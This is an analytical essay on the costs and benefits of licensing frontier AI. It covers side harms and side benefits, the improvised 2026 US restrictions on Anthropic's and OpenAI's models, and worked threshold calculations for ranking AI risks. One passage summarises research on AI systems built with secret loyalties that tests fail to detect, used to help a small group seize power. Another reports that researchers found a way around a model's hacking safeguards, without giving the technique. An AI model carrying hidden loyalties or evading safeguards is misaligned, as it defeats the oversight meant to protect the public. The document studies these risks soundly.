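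Their argument lowers the estimated harm of a ban, but not to zero. A hospital that holds a copy of a model can move it from one data centre to another, and the developer can't raise the price or withdraw it. This protects the hospital against a dominant model supplier, even if it still buys its chips from a dominant chip supplier. An analyst should count the loss of these protections as a harm of the ban, but not the whole difference between today's industry and an ideally competitive one.

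AI could also concentrate political power without any restrictions. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed how a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some plots fail because too few do. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. A developer could also build systems with secret loyalties that tests fail to detect, or a few insiders could keep AI's best abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design for themselves.

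Merging a country's leading developers into one government project would make the last of these routes easier, because nobody outside the project would have comparable systems to notice or resist a plot. The three authors therefore treat centralization as a source of risk. They want developers to share frontier systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. But they also want audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight of frontier developers. A licensing law could require such audits.

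Licensing and a centralized project can therefore have opposite effects on the risk of a coup, although critics may describe both as concentrating power. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup over 20 years is 1 percent with several unlicensed developers, 3 percent with a single government project and 0.8 percent with several developers who must pass an audit. The project raises the risk by 2 percentage points, while the licence lowers it by 0.2. If the licence also drove out all but one developer, it could easily raise the risk instead. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so real estimates would rest on judgments about each step.

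The baseline also shows when a temporary restriction does permanent harm. If a ban delays a model's release by three months and the market then returns to the course it would have taken, the harm ends soon after. If a small developer runs out of money in that time, it may never come back. The companies that Gross studied could have returned to their old fields in 1946, but many had still not done so by 1960.

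### Side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts using the method built on Graham and Wiener's work look for a regulation's unintended harms and ignore its unintended benefits. Counting only the harms makes regulations look worse than they are. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies that cut greenhouse gases are likely to also reduce ordinary air pollution.

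Rascoff and Revesz thought that American institutions made the bias worse. They argued that the White House office that reviews regulations, which John Graham began to head in 2001, paid more attention to side harms than to side benefits, and that courts did too. In a case about limits on ground-level ozone, a federal court told the EPA to consider whether less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light and cause skin cancers and cataracts. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health law might oblige the agency to consider only half of a substance's effects. The agency studied the question and found the possible harm negligible next to the health benefits of the limits, though two economists complained that it had given the evidence too little weight.

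Judge Williams's reasoning supports counting side benefits just as strongly. Graham and Wiener defended their narrower focus by pointing to political incentives, a defence that Rascoff and Revesz reject. The defence has some merit, since an agency that wants a rule has good reason to advertise the rule's benefits but no reason to look for its harms. But that is a reason to have somebody else check the agency's list of benefits, not to leave benefits out. The defence also doesn't apply to critics of AI licensing, who have no reason to look for licensing's benefits.

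Licensing might have several:

- It could give officials information. The pathogen rules told the government which laboratories held anthrax and required them to report accidents, and a licensing law could do the same for powerful models.
- It could reduce ordinary crime. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that use of proprietary models may be easier to monitor, so checks designed to catch terrorists might also catch fraudsters, at some cost to everyone's privacy.
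- It could protect developers from theft, if a licence required them to guard their weights. That would help against foreign governments as well as terrorists.
- It could encourage people to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how American rules for small drones in 2016 ended legal uncertainty, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. A hospital might likewise be readier to buy a model that has passed an official test.

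The drone example shows that regulation can increase the use of a technology, but those rules didn't limit access to a few approved manufacturers. A slow or unpredictable licensing office could create as much uncertainty as it removed.

An analyst has to measure side benefits against the same baseline as side harms. California's SB 53, for example, already requires developers to report incidents without requiring a licence, so an analyst there could credit a licence only with the reports that developers would not otherwise have made.

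## What happened when the United States restricted frontier models in 2026

Rules on pathogens, patents and encryption give only indirect evidence about what restrictions on AI would do. Some direct evidence came in 2026, when American officials limited who could use the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials improvised these limits, which lasted only weeks.

### From Project Glasswing to the export order

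The restrictions began as a company's own decision. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. About 50 organizations had access in the first month.

Some officials wanted the government to make such decisions. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) recounts. In May President Trump withdrew a draft order with a 90-day review period hours before he was due to sign it, amid worries that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

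On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help select. The section that sets this up disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer applies only to that section, so it left the Commerce Department's existing export powers unchanged.

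Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

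### How the controls ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

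In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It also promised to report serious ways around the safeguards, supply computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The company had also trained a new filter to block the technique that Amazon found.

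OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called this voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". After further tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, OpenAI announced a public release for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

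| Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit | Dates of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | Anthropic | From April |
| Fable 5 | Nobody | Commerce barred foreigners, Anthropic suspended everyone | June 12 to July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody, then over 100 American organizations | The same, with government approval for the partial return | June 12 to June 26, then partial |
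| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies at first | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 to July 9 |

Agencies finished the voluntary review framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for it to be published. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

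Members of Congress have introduced at least two relevant bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and several senators have written to the administration asking for details of the framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the bills early attempts to deal with some of the problems.

### Lost defensive use

Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks and to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Such models can help defenders fix software flaws. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mozilla's Firefox team, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws.

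The projects had patched only 97 of them, or 6 percent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and acknowledges that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Another two weeks of discoveries in June would therefore mostly have added to the backlog. The order also did not cover Anthropic's other models, so any partner that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it.

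These figures are not good enough for a precise estimate. Bruce Schneier found it odd that projects had patched so few of the flaws, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined the programme's public ledger and judged such tools very useful, but found many discrepancies in the data. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates do not show when each finding became public, and nobody can use them to count the repairs that the June order delayed.

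More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. They argued that other models already had comparable abilities, so the order took tools from defenders without removing the danger. There is some evidence that comparable models existed. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, and ten attempts are too few to show that either is better. But if other models were good enough for attackers, they should have been good enough for many defenders too, so the easier Fable 5 was to replace, the less the order would have helped or harmed. Defenders may still have lost more than attackers, because a bank can need weeks to approve a new supplier, while a criminal can switch the same day.

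The new filter may cause the more lasting harm. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company has not said how many more. It hopes to reduce these false alarms, but until it does, programmers who use Fable 5 will have more of their harmless requests flagged because of a flaw that Anthropic considers minor.

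The Stimson Center also predicted that restricting models would weaken defence because officials would neglect the systems those models might attack. Executive Order 14409 only partly supports this prediction. One section of the order covers defence, including a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Stimson Center considers these measures vague and points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the agency responsible for much of this work. This is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that restricting models caused the neglect, since a government can underfund cybersecurity without restricting anything.

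### Unclear criteria

The best-documented harm is the lack of clear criteria. The June 12 letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw. Officials published no technical finding and no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, around the same time, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the executive order into effect.

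Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not resolve a basic dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. His claim and Anthropic's account could both be true, contrary to what Krikorian thinks, if Anthropic had heard a description of the flaw, judged it trivial and declined to act. In that case the disagreement was about how serious a flaw must be before a company has to fix it, which a published standard would settle.

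When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. No developer could test a model against that standard. OpenAI could not rely on its own safety policy to predict restrictions either. The government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though the company said the model had not reached the policy's "Cyber Critical" level.

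Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has become one of the sharpest critics of this approach. On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the executive order had created involuntary licensing in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Ball may have an interest in the matter, because he announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he was joining one of the affected companies. His claim about what officials know is an inference, but anyone can see that the government has published no requirements.

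Ball also explained why uncertainty is expensive for developers, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and its developer earns much of that back in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, an 18-day delay uses up about 15 percent of it. The loss in sales would be smaller if customers waited. Nobody has published figures for either company's losses.

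Some secrecy is defensible because, as Tillipman accepts, developers would train their models to pass a test if they could see its questions. But Tillipman wants the government to publish the method, explain what a result means, and provide a way to challenge it. The executive order provides none of these, and it expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

Anthropic has proposed a standard for judging ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each one by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the flaw behind the June order would score very low on the first criterion. A company has an interest in a scale that makes its own flaws look minor, so someone else should probably set the thresholds.

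### Privileged access for trusted partners

Organizations with government approval got better models than everyone else. About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before the public did, and more than 100 American organizations regained Mythos 5 while Anthropic's other customers were still waiting for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on September 1, but its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

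Not all of this privilege counts as a harm of government control. Anthropic was choosing partners for Mythos two months before the executive order, so access to it would probably have been unequal even without government action. Government action gave officials a say in who the partners were and, in the case of GPT-5.6, caused a delay that OpenAI had not wanted.

The larger worry is that temporary exclusive access will become permanent. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published before the June 12 order, pointed out that Executive Order 14409 never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. The leading companies might therefore agree with officials to control the market together. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 don't fit this prediction, since both reached the public within weeks. Mythos comes closer, although Anthropic, not the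 government, first restricted it.

Smaller companies have a documented complaint about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a Semafor report that the White House previewed it for selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Large companies can therefore prepare for the review, while small ones have to guess what it involves.

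How much this matters depends on whether small developers will face the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that open models would be exempt. If so, the burden falls mainly on the large closed developers, and the framework could help their open competitors. It would also do little to stop attackers who are willing to use an open model some months behind the frontier. No study has yet measured whether the events of 2026 made the market more concentrated.

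### Political leverage

Anthropic and the government were already in conflict when Commerce issued its order. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In June, a temporary court order was blocking the designation.

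The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

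It is not known whether the export order was also retaliation. The history makes that plausible, as does a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But the order followed a real report from another company's researchers, and officials lifted it within weeks. They also limited GPT-5.6, which retaliation can't explain, because OpenAI was on much better terms with them. Retaliation might still explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but so might the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

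The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that the power has no checks. In its hypothetical examples, officials secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election, or hold back a model that competes with a company the president's family has invested in. It documents no case of an official demanding political changes to a model in return for its release.

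The think tank also argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI noticed. OpenAI probably did, but fear of the order can't fully explain its cooperation. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

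Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come through government contracts. The leading developers all want to sell to the government, which could give better scores to bidders that take part in the voluntary review, and later accept bids only from them. Similarly, a federal programme for approving cloud services began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition for selling to them, and was eventually written into statute. The Department of Energy already makes compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles a condition of some awards and payments, but the use of contracts to press developers into the frontier review is still a prediction.

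### Foreign customers turning elsewhere

Foreign users had the clearest warning of any group, because the June order named them as the users to cut off. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its wider group of foreign and domestic Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than the American organizations approved on June 26. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

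The Stimson Center forecasts that other countries will turn to alternatives, most likely Chinese ones, because they see that Washington can withhold American AI at will. Ball argues that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody will spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers.

Customers do have alternatives to American models. Krikorian notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the order, and that Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2. Both companies must have started work on these models long before June 12, so the releases were not a reaction to the order. Neither the Stimson Center nor Ball gives figures for how many customers left American companies. Measuring that would require sales or usage data by country from before and after June, compared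 with the trend at American companies that faced no controls. Chinese open models were already becoming popular because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so growth in their use since June could have several causes.

### Attacks prevented and time gained

No public report identifies an attack that the June controls prevented. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found, according to Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 offline did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had a strong incentive to downplay the problem, but the government has published nothing that contradicts its account. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

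A prevented attack may leave no trace. Someone who meant to misuse Fable 5 in the second half of June and gave up would not appear in any statistics. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a harm such as lost sales, which a company can count.

Officials gained some time. Glasswing gave defenders about two months between the first Mythos model and the public release of Fable 5. The export order added 18 days and the limit on GPT-5.6 added 13. Those two delays are short compared with the several months by which open models already trail the frontier in hacking, and most organizations can't replace old equipment in 18 days. The later delays helped developers and testers more than defenders, because Anthropic trained its new filter and CAISI examined both companies' models. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, the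 order may have prompted the repair. But the repair achieved little if the flaw gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic claims.

Krikorian, who opposed the order, grants that export controls can buy "friction and time", but doesn't estimate how much the time was worth.

### The case for a mandatory regime

Some critics thought the executive order too weak. The Just Security article that recounts Hassett's proposal argues that a voluntary review can't bind a developer that doesn't want to cooperate, as a safety rule must. Today's leading companies may take part, but a reckless company or one controlled by a foreign adversary could refuse, and a cooperative company could later withdraw. The article proposes starting with hacking because it is relatively easy to test. Evaluators can check whether a flaw exists and whether the model exploits it, whereas experts disagree much more about whether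 a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government found a way to bind an unwilling developer. This weakens the argument that officials were powerless without a mandatory review, but strengthens a different argument for one. If alarmed officials will use whatever power they have, the realistic alternative to a licensing law may be licensing without one, which is worse for developers and users. Anthropic seems to have drawn this conclusion. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

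The June dispute also shows a difficulty with the proposal. People disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, though nobody doubted that the underlying model was very good at hacking. A test of the model's abilities can't settle that disagreement, so a mandatory review would also need a standard for safeguards. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to tricks is probably impossible, so legislators would have to decide how much imperfection to allow.

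Many of the other critics accept some control too. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The Stimson Center is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, since it doubts that restriction is a sound long-term strategy, however carefully officials carry it out.

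### Improvised control and licensing by law

Several of the harms came from the way officials acted, and a statute could avoid them. Anthropic cut off Americans only because it had no time to work out who was foreign. A month's notice might have spared them, though the supposed danger would have remained for that month. With published criteria, OpenAI would have known what it needed to show, and with a right of appeal, Anthropic could have formally argued that the flaw was trivial. Not all of these harms can be attributed to licensing, because the policy lacked most of what makes licensing lawful and predictable.

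The short duration of the controls biases the evidence in the other direction, toward understating the harms of restriction. Eighteen days is too short for small developers to go bankrupt, foreign ministries to replace their software or a generation of researchers to lose touch with the frontier. The skeptics' main predictions, about a concentrated market and neglected defences, concern years of restriction. That they did not visibly come true in June does not show that a permanent licensing office would avoid these harms.

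Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalize from. It was suing the government and was one of only a few developers at the frontier, with a valuation of roughly $1 trillion. It could survive losing its best product for two weeks and negotiate to get it back, while a small company might have accepted any condition or gone out of business.

Secrecy is the harm most likely to remain if a law replaces the improvised process. Congress could make the review compulsory but leave the NSA's benchmark classified, and developers would then be legally required to meet a standard they could not read.

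## Combining the estimates: a worked ranking with numbers

Anyone ranking AI risks has to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with the harm a remedy will do even if that loss would never have happened. A first attempt needs only four estimates. Let *q* be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody adopts a new remedy, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *r* be the share of the danger that the remedy removes, and *C* the remedy's total harm, including the money spent on it and any damage to competition, privacy and freedom.

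### The threshold for acting

The size of the danger is *q* × *L*. The remedy removes a share *r* of this, so it is worth adopting when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives

*q* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the probability above which the remedy does more good than harm. If the remedy turns out to be twice as harmful, this threshold doubles, but *q* does not change.

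Doctors have long used a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should treat a patient, order a test or do neither. When no test is available, the doctor should treat if the probability exceeds *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. A policy against catastrophe gains *rL* − *C* if the catastrophe was coming and loses *C* if it wasn't. Substituting these for *B* and *H* gives *C* ÷ (*rL*) again.

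People argue about *q* far more than *r*, but *r* matters just as much. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which values a life at $10 million. If the risk arises over two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, "depending on the effectiveness" of the spending, which is *r*. If the money removed only a fifth of the risk, the justified amount would fall to about 1 percent of GDP a year, and if nobody knew how to reduce the risk, it would be zero.

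Values affect the threshold too. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner who weighs very fast economic growth against the risk that AI will cause human extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. That result reverses only if they assume that extra wealth can make people better off without limit. In the rule above, forgone wealth is part of *C*, so people who agree on every probability can still have very different thresholds.

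### An invented example

These numbers are invented. Suppose a catastrophe has a 4 percent probability and would do 1,000 units of harm, so its size is 40. Another risk, a systemic one, has a size of 25, and the best remedy for it would do 2 units more good than harm. Governments could address the catastrophe by restricting frontier models or by building resilience. Each of the three remedies needs the same budget, and the figures already include that cost.

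| Remedy | Share of danger removed (*r*) | Benefit (*q* × *r* × *L*) | Cost (*C*) | Net worth | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 0.20 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Resilience | 0.15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.67% |
| Best remedy for the systemic risk | – | – | – | 2 | – |

With resilience available, the catastrophe ranks first, because 5 is more than 2. If restriction were its only remedy, it would score 1 and rank second. Proof that restriction does 7 units of harm, or even 70, would not change the first-place ranking.

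If a second budget becomes available after the first has gone to resilience, the remaining danger is 34. Restriction would remove a fifth of it, or 6.8, but cause harm of 7, so the second budget should go to the systemic risk. If *q* is 8 percent instead, resilience leaves a danger of 68. Restriction then removes 13.6 for the same harm of 7 and easily beats the systemic risk's remedy. With resilience in place, restriction prevents more harm than it causes when *q* is above 7 ÷ (0.2 × 850), or about 4.1 percent.

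If one person puts *q* at 4 percent and another puts it at 8 percent, they therefore agree about resilience but disagree about restriction. The calculation assumes that restriction removes the same share of the danger whether or not resilience is in place. Restriction would remove less if both remedies stopped the same attacks, and more if it gave defenders extra time and they used it.

Suppose an analyst's dislike of restriction lowers the estimate of *q* from 4 percent to 1 percent. Campbell and Kay call this bias solution aversion. The catastrophe now has a size of 10, and resilience is worth 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. Addressing the systemic risk is worth 2, so a single budget goes there instead. If the true probability was 4 percent, the mistake loses 3 units. The only remedy it displaces is resilience, which nobody objected to. Restriction had already lost to resilience at 4 percent and was not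 worth adding to it, so the analyst gained nothing from the lower estimate.

### When more research is worth more than either remedy

Suppose the 4 percent average for *q* comes from two equally likely values, 1 percent and 7 percent, and resilience is already in place. Restriction would lose 5.3 units if *q* is 1 percent and gain 4.9 if it is 7 percent. That is an average loss of 0.2 units, so without further evidence the best choice is not to restrict. If research could reveal which value is right, governments could restrict only if *q* is 7 percent, and would gain 4.9 units half of the time. The research would therefore be worth up to 2.45 units before subtracting its cost, which is more than the best remedy for the systemic risk is worth.

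The medical version of the rule allows for this. A doctor should do nothing when the probability of disease is low enough, treat when it is high enough, and test first when it falls in between. The range for testing is wide when the treatment is dangerous and the test is cheap and reliable. That is a fair reason to study how much models help attackers before adopting a harmful restriction. There is little reason to delay resilience, which in this example is worthwhile at both 1 percent and 7 percent. Research is also of little use if it takes three years and the ability will spread in six months.

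### Harms that nobody can price

A loss of liberty is hard to value, so it may not be possible to express *C* as a single number. Regulators partly get around this by working backwards from the decision. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, tells officials to calculate *switching values*, the points at which a change in one estimate would reverse the conclusion. The law professor Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends much the same method, which he calls *breakeven analysis*.

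Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) gives the example of an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, possibly more, and to bring benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead anyway, pointing out that many of the victims are small children and that the driver is sometimes the child's own parent. On most reasonable assumptions, such considerations had to be worth at least $200 million for the rule to make sense. People can argue about whether they meet that threshold without agreeing on an exact value.

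The same method works for restriction. Suppose that 4 of its 7 units of cost are money and lost business, and the other 3 are a guess at the value of lost liberty. Once resilience is in place, restriction gains 6.8, so it is worthwhile only if the lost liberty is worth less than 2.8. A legislature can debate whether the loss is larger or smaller than that, but any decision it makes puts some value on liberty, as Sunstein says of human dignity.

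Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, doubts that breakeven analysis helps much in the hardest cases. Officials use it when they can't make a reliable estimate, and he sees little reason to think they can then reliably judge whether the answer is above or below a threshold. They tend to ignore unlikely but terrible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that *q* is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 31 percent. An official who asks whether *q* is "probably" above the 3.5 percent threshold for restriction will say no, and will be right nine times out of ten. But the average value of *q* is 4 percent, above the threshold.

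HM Treasury tells officials to use summary figures of this kind to compare options with the same objective, not proposals with different objectives. Restriction and resilience can be compared this way because both aim to prevent the catastrophe, but a remedy for inequality has a different objective. The order of the remedies within one danger is therefore more trustworthy than the order of the dangers.

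### Counting the concentration of power twice

Suppose the rival systemic risk is the concentration of power, and licensing would raise it from 25 to 30. Of the 7 units of harm that licensing causes, 5 come from this increase and 2 from everything else. An analyst who expects licensing to go ahead may list concentration at 30 and also count all 7 units against licensing when working out the priority of the catastrophe. This counts the same 5 units twice, making concentration look bigger and the catastrophe look less worth working on.

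Using one baseline throughout avoids the error, which comes from taking the catastrophe estimate from one scenario and the concentration estimate from the other. If there is no licensing yet, the catastrophe is 40, concentration is 25, and adopting a licensing law has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 7. If licensing is already in force, the catastrophe is 32, concentration is 30, and repealing the law would avoid the harm of 7 but lose the benefit of 8. Licensing comes out ahead by 1 with either baseline.

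A defender of licensing can make the opposite mistake by entering concentration at 25 and leaving it out of the harms of licensing because it is "already on the list". The ranking then omits the extra 5 units.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists concentration of power both as a systemic risk and as an effect of nonproliferation. Both entries can be right, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate the size of either harm, so a reader who adds the two together can easily count some of the harm twice.

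Treating concentration as a danger with its own remedies can also make licensing worth adopting. Suppose the best of those remedies is a competition policy that removes a fifth of the concentration at a cost of 3, for a net benefit of 5 − 3 = 2, as before. With that policy in place, licensing adds 4 units of concentration instead of 5, so its total cost falls from 7 to 6. Adding licensing to resilience still gains 6.8, which now exceeds its cost. An analyst who judges each remedy separately would reject licensing, even though it is worth having as part of the package.

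### When a remedy makes the danger worse

So far *r* has been positive, but some of the most serious objections to nonproliferation imply that it is negative. Suppose restriction prevents 20 percent of the danger, but the shared flaws and neglected defences it causes add 25 percent. Then *r* is −0.05. At a *q* of 4 percent, restriction adds 2 units of danger to its 7 units of other harm, for a net loss of 9. At 8 percent the loss is 11. Because the loss grows with *q*, no probability would justify restriction, and people who think the danger is more likely should oppose it more strongly.

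A skeptic who believes this doesn't need to argue that catastrophe is unlikely. A defender of restriction can't answer this skeptic by raising the estimate of *q*, and has to show that restriction works.

Restriction might also displace resilience without making the danger worse than it is today. If officials who license models then neglect every other defence, the danger in the example falls from 40 to 32, whereas resilience alone would have brought it to 34. Compared with resilience alone, licensing removes 2 more units of danger and avoids the 1 unit of harm that resilience would have caused, but it causes 7 units of harm itself, for a net loss of 4. At a *q* of 8 percent the net loss is still 2, though licensing would have passed comfortably if officials had kept the other defences going. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether restriction causes such neglect.

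The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, disputes both halves of their case. It argues that a few allusions to single points of failure can't show that governments respond better to shocks when AI is widespread. Its counterexample is a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack, which would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies that nonproliferation must concentrate power, because most real proposals restrict large companies or rely on treaties between states. The group says it knows of hardly anyone who wants to ban open models and leave corporate ones alone. Rules that hold back the biggest companies could reduce *C*.

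The bank analogy is a good reply to a general claim that dispersal increases safety, but it doesn't address a flaw in the bank itself. If informed people can't agree on the sign of *r*, they can average over the possibilities. If 0.2 and −0.05 are equally likely, the average is 0.075, and restriction needs a *q* above 9.3 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

### The objection to using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise because they think there is no sound basis for any value of *q*. Their 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology makes the case in the most detail. It discusses a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, in which experts spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent.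 The median for people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 percent.

If those figures were estimates of *q* in the invented example, the AI experts' lowest estimates would be too low to justify resilience, and their highest would justify both resilience and restriction. A method whose recommendation depends this much on which expert an official consults isn't much use to the official.

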